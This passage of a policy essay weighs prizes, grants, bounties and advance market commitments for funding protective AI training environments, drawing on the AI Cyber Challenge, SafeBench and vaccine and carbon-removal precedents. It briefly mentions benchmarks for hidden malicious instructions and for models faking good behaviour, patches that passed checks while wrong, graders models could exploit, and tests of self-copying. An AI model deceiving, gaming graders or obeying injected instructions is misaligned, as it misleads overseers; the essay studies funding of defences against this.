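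When Delaney posted the essay on a forum under the name OscarD, a reader called Austin replied that prize enthusiasts put too much weight on the size of the pot and too little on finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. Austin thought a blog's book-review contest had been very good at finding writers, while some contests for criticism and new ideas had disappointed despite offering much larger prizes. Few people can build environments well, so a contest that found some of them might be worth running even if none of the entries was good enough to use.

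### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest precedent is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Teams built systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*. Several of them competed, including members of the winning team, and others helped organise it, so they know it well but aren't impartial. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, which lasted about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on old bugs, in versions of 24 software projects. Teams earned points for four kinds of submission.

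| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a warning from a code scanner is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers based these weights on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. For the first three kinds, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The organisers then reduced a team's score on each challenge according to r, the share of its submissions that were accurate. Their examples fit a multiplier of

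1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6% of its points, and one with 40% lost 13%.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later raised that count to 25, with patches for 12. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

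DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this covers computing and model fees for one successful submission of any kind, including a correct verdict on a warning. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. One team working alone would have spent less, since all seven worked on the same flaws. The prizes cost far more, but they paid for systems that other people could keep using.

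### What the scoring rewarded

Zhang and colleagues tried standard techniques on the same flaws in the laboratory. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until it fails, found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given the inputs that triggered the flaws. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

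The results depended more on reliability than on ingenuity. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, largely because its system kept working for the whole final. The second-place company, Trail of Bits, scored 219.4. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed some of the rival systems. DARPA may have been content with this outcome, since reliable systems are useful, but a funder who wanted new methods could have been disappointed after paying the same prizes.

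The scoring was also lenient towards wrong answers. By the formula above, a team with only one accurate submission in four would keep 68% of its points. Only 31.7% of the patches from Theori, a security company, and 23.3% of those from another finalist were accurate, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. The penalty took 16.3 points from Theori and moved it from second place to third, but it still won $1.5 million. Volunteer maintainers don't have time to deal with two bad patches for every good one, so an environment meant to help them should penalize wrong patches more heavily.

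Shen and colleagues also found that wrong patches can pass automatic checks. Claude Code produced patches that passed every check for 53 of the flaws, but 20 of those patches were wrong. The agent's model fees came to about $120, but the experts needed a person-week to review its patches. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports a similar problem, with reviewers judging 20 to 40% of 630 AI-written patches wrong.

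Delaney's main warning about prizes is that people will exploit badly written winning conditions. A prize for environments would have this problem twice, because builders could exploit the contest's rules and models could later exploit the builders' graders. A funder could hold back part of the money until outsiders have spent a few weeks trying to fool each grader. The funder would also have to budget for expert review, which may cost more than the computing.

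Rehearsals also help organisers find problems in their scoring rules. In the semifinal, a team could get credit for a patch only if it had also triggered the flaw, which penalised teams that were better at repair than discovery. The organisers noticed this and, in the final, tested each patch against triggering inputs from all the teams. They also held three unscored rounds before the final. A small foundation could similarly test its rules on a dozen tasks before announcing a prize.

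### What happened to the winning systems

DARPA required teams to agree to release their systems as a condition of accepting prizes, and all seven finalists released them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that more than half a year later the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud set-up that had since shut down. Each team had also built its own version of basic tools, such as those for limiting spending on models, and nobody could easily combine one team's bug-finder with another's patcher.

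The criticism was slightly too broad. On the day DARPA announced the results, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) introduced a version of its system for an ordinary laptop and a small budget. Two other teams also released standalone versions. In an August 2026 conference abstract, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) limited the claim to the "majority" of the systems. They were also promoting a replacement, a shared framework that can run the systems on more than 1,000 open-source projects without adapting them to each project. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, adopted the framework in April 2026. Diecks reports that Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including PHP.

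DARPA and ARPA-H also encouraged use of the systems after the final by offering the seven teams another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software, with a limit of $10,000 per project. By March 2026, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. The companies that run critical infrastructure were harder to reach. Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success through a project with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices.

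A lab that received a donated environment could run into the same technical problems. If the environment depends on its builder's servers, or on software that only the builder understands, a busy engineer will give up on it. A funder can reduce this risk by withholding the last payment until someone outside the project has installed and run the environment on an ordinary machine.

The contest also produced material for training. DARPA promised to release the challenges and the competition framework, which include flawed programs and ways to test repairs. Any prize for doing a protective task well would produce similar material, because the organisers need an environment to judge the entries.

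### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, held a much smaller contest for benchmarks, called SafeBench. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the contest attracted nearly 100 entries and distributed $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to measure.

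The prize money averages about $2,500 per entry. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for a human researcher, that pays for less than 17 hours of work, far too little to build a serious benchmark. Most entrants must have had other funding for the work or another reason to do it.

The history of two first-prize winners supports this. AgentDojo tests whether AI agents can resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Invariant Labs, which built it with the university ETH Zurich, had already released it and presented it at a major conference in 2024. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says it supported Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, through a 2023 call for proposals. SafeBench opened in March 2024, so it may have encouraged some teams to finish or publish their benchmarks, but it probably paid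 for very little of their development.

*BountyBench* (2025) describes Cybench as the only open-source cybersecurity benchmark that the British and American AI institutes used in their joint testing before a model's release, and Anthropic used it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Center for AI Safety mentioned such uses when it announced the winners, so the award cannot have caused them. They also involved only testing, so they don't show whether a lab would train on a similar set of tasks.

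Few of the winning benchmarks would have made good protective environments. Cybench and CVE-Bench score a model for breaking into systems, and two others cover attacks on models. AgentDojo and Poser come closer. AgentDojo includes defences, and Poser tests methods for catching models that only pretend to be well behaved.

### Grants and bounties for evaluations

Coefficient Giving spends far more on benchmarks than SafeBench did. Under its 2023 call, the funder, then named Open Philanthropy, recommended $2.94 million for a team at Stanford University and $2.08 million for one at New York University. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025) records another $3.39 million over three years, under a later call for proposals. The three grants total about 34 times the SafeBench prize money.

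All three grants fund measurements of how well AI agents can carry out cyber operations, and the Berkeley grant is explicitly about attacks. This focus was deliberate, since the later call was for tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, with a preference for specific dangerous abilities over general ones. So even charitable money for evaluations has gone largely to measuring dangerous abilities, which is also BlueDot's complaint about the labs.

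Coefficient Giving's application process could work just as well for protective tasks. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, which the funder suggested should take no more than an hour, and those who looked promising then spent two to six hours on a full proposal. Rejected applicants therefore lost a day at most, whereas someone who enters a prize contest and doesn't win may lose months of work.

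The UK's AI Security Institute combined push and pull funding in a bounty programme that began in late 2024. Applicants first submitted only a design. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing, then built the evaluation with feedback from the institute's staff. If the result met the criteria, the institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 per task. Labs usually pay much less, $200 to $2,000 per task, but the institute wanted unusually demanding tasks. The tasks also tested for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself across the internet.

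This arrangement addresses several problems with prizes. Builders risk only the time it takes to write a design, the funder doesn't pay in full for bad work, and two people with the same idea can find out before both have built it. The institute offered to introduce such applicants to each other. But its staff had to assess every design and advise every builder, which a foundation without technical employees could not do.

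### Money for training environments

Some programmes come closer to paying for protective training itself. DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments* describes a project to build realistic simulated networks and train AI agents to defend them against skilled, persistent intruders. Its researchers are meant to explore using reinforcement learning to make networks more secure. The project covers both the environments and the agents, so it can succeed without a frontier lab. If the environments are good, labs could also use them to train language models.

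A 2026 competition paid for data that could help train monitors to detect lies. According to *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition*, Schmidt Sciences and its partners, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, wanted difficult datasets of lies told by language models. Each selected team would receive $10,000 and up to $2,000 for computing, plus another $15,000 if its data met an agreed specification. More than half of the maximum payment thus depended on the result, but a team that missed the specification would still keep its initial funding. The terms would suit a team building, say, 20 tasks on spotting false reports by AI agents.

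The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* covers oversight of large groups of AI agents. According to a copy of the call on the grants site Granted AI, the funders want testbeds in which agents based on frontier models interact over long periods, with realistic tools and limited budgets. The call is for research, but a testbed that records which agents misbehaved could also be used to train a model to detect them. Google DeepMind, one of the funders, is part of a company that trains frontier models, so that company should at least hear about what the researchers build.

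Companies have also paid for some protective work. Amazon held a contest in which some teams attacked AI coding models and others defended them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that each team received $250,000 in sponsorship, plus computing credits. The judges penalised defenders who blocked too many harmless requests. OpenAI offered $1 million for defensive security projects, in increments of $10,000, and excluded offensive ones.

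### Why subsidise the suppliers of rich companies

If OpenAI and Amazon already fund such work, a charity may be paying for something they would have bought anyway. Frontier labs are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and can easily afford a few thousand dollars for a task. This objection is about additionality, meaning how much of an outcome happened only because of the subsidy.

Even a rich lab has no commercial reason to buy an environment that costs more than it will earn, so it may not buy one without a subsidy. But a lab that expects a charity to pay for hospital tasks may wait for them, even if it had been willing to buy some. The charity would then find that no lab was buying such tasks and take this as proof that its money was needed.

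Additionality also interacts with uptake, the labs' actual use of what a funder supplies. Suppose a funder spends C on N tasks. Let a be the share that labs would not have obtained anyway, and let u be the share of those tasks that at least one lab trains on. The cost of each additional task that someone uses is

C / (N × a × u)

If 500 tasks cost $500,000 in total, each costs $1,000. If half of the tasks are additional, meaning they would not have been made without the funding, and labs use 40% of those, the cost per additional task used is $5,000. If 90% were additional but labs used only 10% of those, it would be about $11,100. These percentages are invented, but there is a real trade-off between funding additional tasks and funding tasks that labs will use, because the tasks labs are most eager to use are the ones they would be most likely to buy anyway.

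To avoid wasting money, funders can ask the builder to offer a sample to labs at the market price first, and subsidise the rest only if the labs decline. They can also make a grant recoverable, so that the builder repays it if the tasks later sell. Another option is to fund versions that labs have little reason to buy, such as private test sets for independent evaluators.

Funders could also require labs to share the cost. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits to the finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge. A funder could similarly offer to build an environment if a lab promises the computing and staff time to train on it. A lab that refuses to contribute anything probably would not have used the environment.

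### Getting a lab to use the environment

Labs may not trust a free environment, and the computing to run it may cost them more than buying the tasks would have. A funder could pay for the computing, but for the 500 hospital tasks in the earlier example this could cost $1.2 million. Few donors would want to pay for a frontier lab's computing, and they would have trouble checking that the lab had spent the money as agreed.

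It might still be worth paying a lab once to train a model with and without the protective tasks and publish the results. A large difference would give other labs a reason to use the tasks at their own expense, and if the difference was small, the funder could stop there.

Building the environment with a lab is cheaper. The lab's engineers could explain what format they need, reject tasks their model always or never solves, and look for weaknesses in the graders. But they might steer the builder towards general skills that earn revenue.

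The third possibility is to release the environment openly, so that it can be useful even if no frontier lab uses it. Academics can train small models on it, as Chandak and colleagues did with forecasting questions, and so can companies that publish their models' weights. Their results may also persuade a frontier lab that the environment is sound. But open release suits only tasks of little use to attackers.

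All three approaches are easier if builders use a common format. The AI Security Institute provided a standard template and a free framework called Inspect for its bounty, and Coefficient Giving encouraged applicants to use Inspect too. If a funder requires one format, labs don't have to adapt each donated environment, although a format designed for testing may need changes before a lab can train with it at scale.

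### Keeping pace with the models

Grants and prizes can be slow compared with AI progress. The table shows how long the main precedents took.

| Programme | Time taken |
|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Two years from launch to final |
| SafeBench | 13 months from opening to planned announcement of winners |
| AI Security Institute bounty | Up to three months to build an evaluation after applications closed |
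| Coefficient Giving's later call | About six weeks to decide whether to investigate a proposal, then up to three years of work for the Berkeley team |

The Center for AI Safety's announcement of SafeBench set the deadline for entries at February 2025 and the award for April. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, gives Cybench scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. About a year after Cybench won its $50,000 prize, the best models could solve every task Anthropic tried. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about frontier models, and it would not be useful for training them either.

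Cybench fits a wider pattern. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". Coefficient Giving shared this worry in its later call and asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days or more. A training set would also need easier tasks, and a way to make harder ones as models improve.

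Prizes for protective environments are hard to design because contestants need stable rules, while the goals keep changing. Delaney notes that research on the inner workings of models could change direction within a year and make a prize for one approach irrelevant. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge dealt with this by changing the rules between the semifinal and the final, but they had two years and a large staff. A foundation would do better to run several short contests, each based on what current models get wrong.

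Funders can make grants quickly if they keep the first one small. A $50,000 grant for 50 tasks needs less investigation than a $3 million grant, and it lets the funder see whether the builder does good work. Long grants are also useful because someone has to replace tasks that have become too easy for models. A three-year grant could require a harder set of tasks every six months and let the funder stop paying once labs start buying the tasks themselves.

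## Advance market commitments for protective environments

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product, or to top up its price, once the product exists and meets a stated specification. Unlike a prize, which usually pays only the winners, it pays for every qualifying unit that someone uses, up to a limit. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) traces the idea to a 2004 book by Kremer and Rachel Glennerster, who wanted companies to develop vaccines for diseases such as malaria that mainly affect countries with little money to pay for them.

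### How the promise works

A funder has to settle five things before suppliers start work:

1. the specification, or what the product must do
2. the total sum, which the funder sets aside so that suppliers can count on it
3. the payment per unit, either the full price or a top-up on what the customer pays
4. the judge, an independent body that decides whether a product qualifies
5. the price that suppliers may charge after the money runs out.

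An advance market commitment is meant to solve the hold-up problem, in which a supplier spends its money first and the customer then pushes the price down. Suppose a vendor must spend $2 million to build a set of tasks worth $3 million to a lab. Before the work starts, any price between the two would benefit both sides. Afterwards, the vendor can't get its $2 million back, and copying the files costs almost nothing, so it would rather take a low price than sell nothing. If the two sides split the $3 million evenly, the vendor gets $1.5 million and loses $0.5 million, so a vendor that expects this won't build the tasks.

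Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, work out how large a fund has to be. Let R be the cost of development, π what the supplier would earn from sales without a commitment (before subtracting R), and β the share of the gains that the supplier wins in bargaining. The smallest fund that makes development worthwhile is

F = (R − π) / β

In the example, F is (2 − 1.5) / 0.5, or $1 million. That is twice the vendor's loss, because bargaining also gives the buyer half of the subsidy. If the tasks were worth only $1 million to the lab, the fund would have to be $3 million.

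Labs often avoid the hold-up problem by signing a contract before the vendor starts. For protective tasks that no lab has ordered, low demand is probably the bigger obstacle, so the fund has to add money as well as assure vendors that they will be paid.

The rules for paying out the money matter as much as the amount. If a fund adds a top-up to each dose of a vaccine until the money runs out, a sole supplier with a small factory can still collect all of it, only more slowly. If the unspent money earns interest for the fund, the delay costs the supplier nothing, and in Kremer and colleagues' model the commitment adds no factory capacity. The commitment works better if a supplier's share of the fund depends on how much it promises to supply.

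A product can also meet the written specification and still be useless. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the country receiving a vaccine should pay a small part of the price, which gives the country a "kill switch" because it can refuse to buy. The donor is less suited to this role because, once the money is locked in a fund, the donor and the supplier can both gain by trading a worthless product to release the money.

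### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, launched the commitment in 2009. According to Gavi, the World Bank held the donors' payments on its balance sheet, so suppliers did not have to rely on the goodwill of six donors.

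The fund divided its money according to how much supply each company promised. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year received a 15% share, or $225 million. The company earned $7.00 a dose until its share ran out, then no more than $3.50 for the rest of its ten-year contract. It received the higher price for about 64 million of the 300 million doses it had promised.

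Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists contracts for 1.75 billion doses by June 2020, with GSK, Pfizer and the Serum Institute of India. By then, the lowest price after the subsidy had fallen from $3.50 to $2.00. Secure PCV Collaborators' *Historic Milestone* reports a further drop to $1.55 and puts worldwide coverage at 71% of infants in 2025. In the 57 lower-income countries that Gavi supports, coverage rose from 56% in 2019 to 75% in 2024. Gavi (2026) attributes most of the final year's increase to India.

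The vaccines have clearly saved many lives, about 700,000 by 2020 on Kremer and colleagues' estimate. It is much less certain how many of those lives the commitment saved, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine's rollout with that of the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

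This comparison was with a single vaccine and was made by economists who helped design the commitment. Outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* suggested checking how robust the estimates were. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also found faster uptake than for two earlier vaccines, but noted that other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization had helped.

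There is little sign that the commitment sped up research. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that it brought forward any of the vaccines in development, although it did encourage multi-dose vials, which cut costs. One pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and others were in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues that the problem was always the price. In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), MSF calculates that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and criticizes Gavi for setting the price without good information on the companies' costs.

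Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company would accept, which may be well above its manufacturing cost. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse $2, though this threshold depends on how else the donors would have used the savings. They concede that at least one of the companies would probably have taken part for less.

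The pneumococcal commitment is therefore fairly good evidence that such a promise can increase the supply of something companies already know how to make, but poor evidence that it can produce an invention. Builders already know how to make many protective environments, such as a simulated network with an intruder planted in it.

### Frontier's carbon removal

Frontier, a company owned by the payments firm Stripe, has applied the idea to a much less mature product, permanent carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it for more than 1,000 years. Frontier began in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. New funding has raised the total to $1.8 billion, with Google and Anthropic among the buyers (Frontier, *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026).

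According to its *Progress* page, Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tons by October 2026, an average of about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%. Most of the money depends on delivery, so buyers lose more time than money when suppliers fall short. In a January letter to buyers, Frontier (2026) reported delays in verifying removals, trouble keeping equipment working at larger scale, and long waits for storage sites.

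When Frontier started, no independent body certified this kind of removal and there were no agreed rules for measuring it. Its position was a little like that of a funder who wants tasks but has no reliable grader. Bebbington (2024), in *Publishing Frontier’s offtake agreement template*, explains how its contracts deal with this:

- The supplier describes the project in detail, and the buyer owes money only for tons that match the description.
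- The supplier has to meet a list of conditions, such as getting a permit, before the buyer's duty to pay begins.
- An independent body verifies each ton. The measurement rules can change as the science improves, but neither side can change them alone, and the price stays the same.
- If a supplier falls too far short, the buyer can leave, but the supplier usually owes no damages.

Frontier chooses its suppliers, whereas the vaccine fund was open to any company whose product qualified. Some of Frontier's criteria require judgements about the future. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* includes, for example, whether a method has "a path" to costing less than $100 a ton. Frontier has more than 60 technical reviewers to help make these judgements, and has examined over 500 companies. A small foundation would find it much easier to copy Frontier's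 contract than to assemble a similar team of reviewers.

By Frontier's count, the number of carbon-removal companies has grown from about a dozen to hundreds since 2022. But other businesses and several governments also began supporting the industry in that period, and there is no comparison like the one with rotavirus. Frontier now worries mainly about whether anyone will buy at a large enough scale later, so it favours projects in places where public policy is likely to cover the cost once its own contracts end. A funder of protective environments has the same problem, because the hospitals will still be short of money when the fund runs out.

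### Buying environments or buying protection

A fund could promise to buy environments, or buy the protection itself. For example, it might pay $5,000 a year for every small clinic that passes an independent test, in which testers plant an intruder and wipe a copy of the clinic's records to see how quickly the clinic recovers. Security companies could meet the standard with a better model, better software around an existing model, or more engineers. If models kept failing at the same job, the companies would have a reason to ask for an environment that taught that job.

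| | Buying environments | Buying the service |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | What makes a task good for training | What counts as a secure clinic |
| **Uptake** | Labs may not train on the tasks | Clinics have to accept the service, but labs may not change their models |
| **Risk of waste** | Good tasks that nobody uses | Payments for clinics that were already safe or were easy to secure |

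The service is closer to what the funder wants, and it also pays for the engineers many clinics lack. But it isn't easy to specify, because a badly protected clinic that nobody attacks looks much like a safe one, and companies may prepare clinics for the test while neglecting everything else. The testers would need to vary their methods and arrive without warning.

Buying the service also gives the fund a better way to stop paying for products that work badly. A clinic manager who pays even $20 a month is likely to cancel a service that keeps locking nurses out of patients' records. If the fund buys environments instead, it could get a similar check by making labs pay part of the price, perhaps $250 of $2,500. That would screen out badly made tasks, but labs might also reject good tasks that earn them nothing, which are the ones the fund is meant to support. A vendor could also secretly refund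 the $250 and collect the subsidy for tasks that the lab never uses.

If the fund buys services, little of the money may reach the labs. At $5,000 a clinic, $5 million protects 1,000 clinics for a year. If the security companies spend a fifth of that on AI models, labs receive $1 million in total and spend some of it on computing to serve the clinics. The 500 hospital tasks in the earlier example cost $1.7 million to build and train on, so this fund alone probably wouldn't persuade a lab to pay for them, though one ten times as large might.

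It makes sense to start by buying the service when current models may already be good enough to provide it. Buying environments is better when trials have shown that models fail at a particular job even with good access and supervision, and at least one lab has said it would train on the tasks.

### A contract for 2,000 tasks

Suppose a foundation has found such a failure and promises to buy 2,000 tasks on defending and restoring small hospitals' computers. It offers $2,500 a task, or $5 million in all. (The contract and its figures are invented, but the price is a little above what labs usually pay.) A task qualifies if it meets three conditions:

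- A specialist who has seen neither the solution nor the grader can complete it.
- Testers who try to get a high score without doing the work all fail.
- Leading models succeed sometimes but not usually, say in 3% to 50% of attempts.

Checking the first of these conditions alone adds $1.2 million if each task takes a specialist four hours at $150 an hour. Checking the third also adds cost because it takes many attempts per task. A model that solves a task 3% of the time has a 14% chance of failing all of 64 tries and a 2% chance of failing all of 128.

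A vendor that spends $2 million on the full set breaks even on average if its chance of acceptance is 40%. If the foundation judges each task separately, the vendor needs 800 of the 2,000 accepted to break even, which is less risky than a single verdict on the whole set.

Competition makes the offer less attractive. If two vendors each spend $2 million and split the contract, neither can receive more than $2.5 million, so each needs an 80% chance of acceptance to break even. Many vendors would refuse those odds when labs are offering them steadier work.

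The foundation could improve the odds by letting one vendor sell the full set if the other fails. With equal and independent chances p, each vendor's expected revenue in millions of dollars is then

p × [2.5p + 5(1 − p)]

which reaches 2 when p is about 55%.

The foundation could also follow Gavi and divide the order before work begins, so that each vendor builds only 1,000 tasks. If $0.5 million of the original $2 million pays for the simulated hospital and the rest for individual tasks, each vendor spends $1.25 million and breaks even at 50%. The foundation would still have two suppliers, and neither would build tasks that it had no chance of selling.

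### Keeping the tasks difficult

A ten-year contract suits a vaccine because the same product can protect each year's babies, but reinforcement-learning tasks can become too easy for models within a year or so. The foundation should therefore test the tasks against the leading models on the day of delivery, or it may pay for skills that models have already learned. Testing at delivery does leave the vendor with the risk that models improve while it is still building the tasks.

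Shorter terms reduce that risk. The foundation could order 500 tasks every six months for two years, so that a sudden advance in AI would spoil at most one delivery. Each new set would have to challenge the models current at the time, so later sets would cost more to build. The table assumes the cost rises by 25% every six months.

| Delivery | Cost to build one task | Break-even chance at a fixed $2,500 | Price that keeps the chance at 40% |
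|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1,000 | 40% | $2,500 |
| 12 months | $1,250 | 50% | $3,125 |
| 18 months | $1,563 | 63% | $3,906 |
| 24 months | $1,953 | 78% | $4,883 |

At a fixed price, a sensible vendor might drop out after the second delivery. If the price rises with the vendor's costs, the foundation would pay about $7.2 million for the 2,000 tasks instead of $5 million. It could instead keep to $5 million and buy fewer tasks in later rounds.

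### Specification, credibility and capture

One objection is that protective skills are harder to specify than a vaccine. Researchers can count infections in a vaccine trial, but meeting the three conditions in the hypothetical contract wouldn't show that training on a task would protect anyone. A vendor could meet them with 2,000 variations on the same broken backup, so the contract would have to list the kinds of equipment and failure that the tasks must cover.

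The commitment could also borrow Frontier's idea of setting conditions that must be met before the duty to buy begins. The vendor would first deliver 50 tasks, and the foundation would train an open model on them and test it on tasks by a different builder. The foundation would have to buy the rest only if the model improved. This test would provide weaker evidence than a vaccine trial, since a frontier model may respond differently to the same training, but it would detect tasks that teach nothing or only the builder's habits.

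For some goals, no such test exists. In the essay on prizes, Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to AI alignment in enough technical detail. Delaney is more optimistic about hardware, and suggests a commitment to buy devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. In *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government has already set aside £150 million as an advance commitment to buy new kinds of AI chip.

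Another objection is that a commitment has to stay credible for years, while AI changes in months. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a commitment has no effect if unspent money goes back to the donor, who then bargains as hard as if there were no fund. The money therefore has to be locked away, but a foundation that locks up $5 million for five years may find that models have learned the skill without its help. IFP similarly warns that proving mathematically that critical software is secure, which is very expensive today, might become cheap as AI improves.

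This problem is less serious for environments than for vaccines, because a vendor can build tasks in months and doesn't need a factory. The foundation could commit enough money for the next two deliveries and decide every six months whether to add another. This would always guarantee vendors about a year of demand without tying up more than a year of the foundation's spending. The foundation would have to commit for longer when buying services, because a clinic that depends on free protection would be in trouble if the protection stopped suddenly.

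Established suppliers may also influence the terms in their own favor. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a nearly finished product have the strongest reason to lobby, and may seek a specification that fits their approach and excludes their rivals'. For example, a vendor that already sells simulated offices might lobby for hospital tasks that involve filing invoices.

Gavi tried to leave room for newcomers by keeping 70% of the fund unallocated after the first contracts. The Serum Institute joined only in 2020, at a price more than 30% below the previous lowest, and received 5% of the fund. Gavi's evaluation partly attributes the weak price competition to this late entry. New environment vendors could enter much faster, so reserving part of each order for them would be more useful here. The foundation should also ask bidders for their costs, as MSF recommends for vaccines, and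 keep anyone who sells tasks off the panel that judges them.

### When to use a commitment and when to use a grant

An advance commitment to buy environments suits tasks that builders already know how to grade, that several vendors could produce, and that somebody has agreed to use. Environments for restoring unusual hospital systems and spotting intrusions from incomplete logs could meet these conditions if a lab promised the computing power to use them. Private tests for catching AI agents that sabotage code or lie about their work fit even better, because the buyers would be outside evaluators who already want them.

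It would be simpler to buy forecasts of disease outbreaks directly. A fund could pay for each forecast according to its Brier score and let forecasting companies decide whether to train a new model. Buying services directly also suits clinics and water utilities whose main shortage is staff.

A grant is a better way to fund research into grading than an advance market commitment or a prize. It is also better than an advance market commitment when only one team can do the work, since there is no competition to organise, or when a public specification would help attackers.

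Small builders may need both kinds of support, because they can't pay this month's wages with money promised in a year. Frontier pays early-stage companies about $250,000 to $1.5 million, at least partly in advance, and reserves its commitments of $10 million to $50 million for suppliers that are ready to grow. A later Gavi scheme for African vaccine manufacturers pays $10 million to $25 million when a company reaches a milestone, then 30 to 50 cents for each dose. For the hospital tasks, a foundation could give two or three builders $50,000 each to make the first 50, then offer the larger contract to those whose tasks pass.
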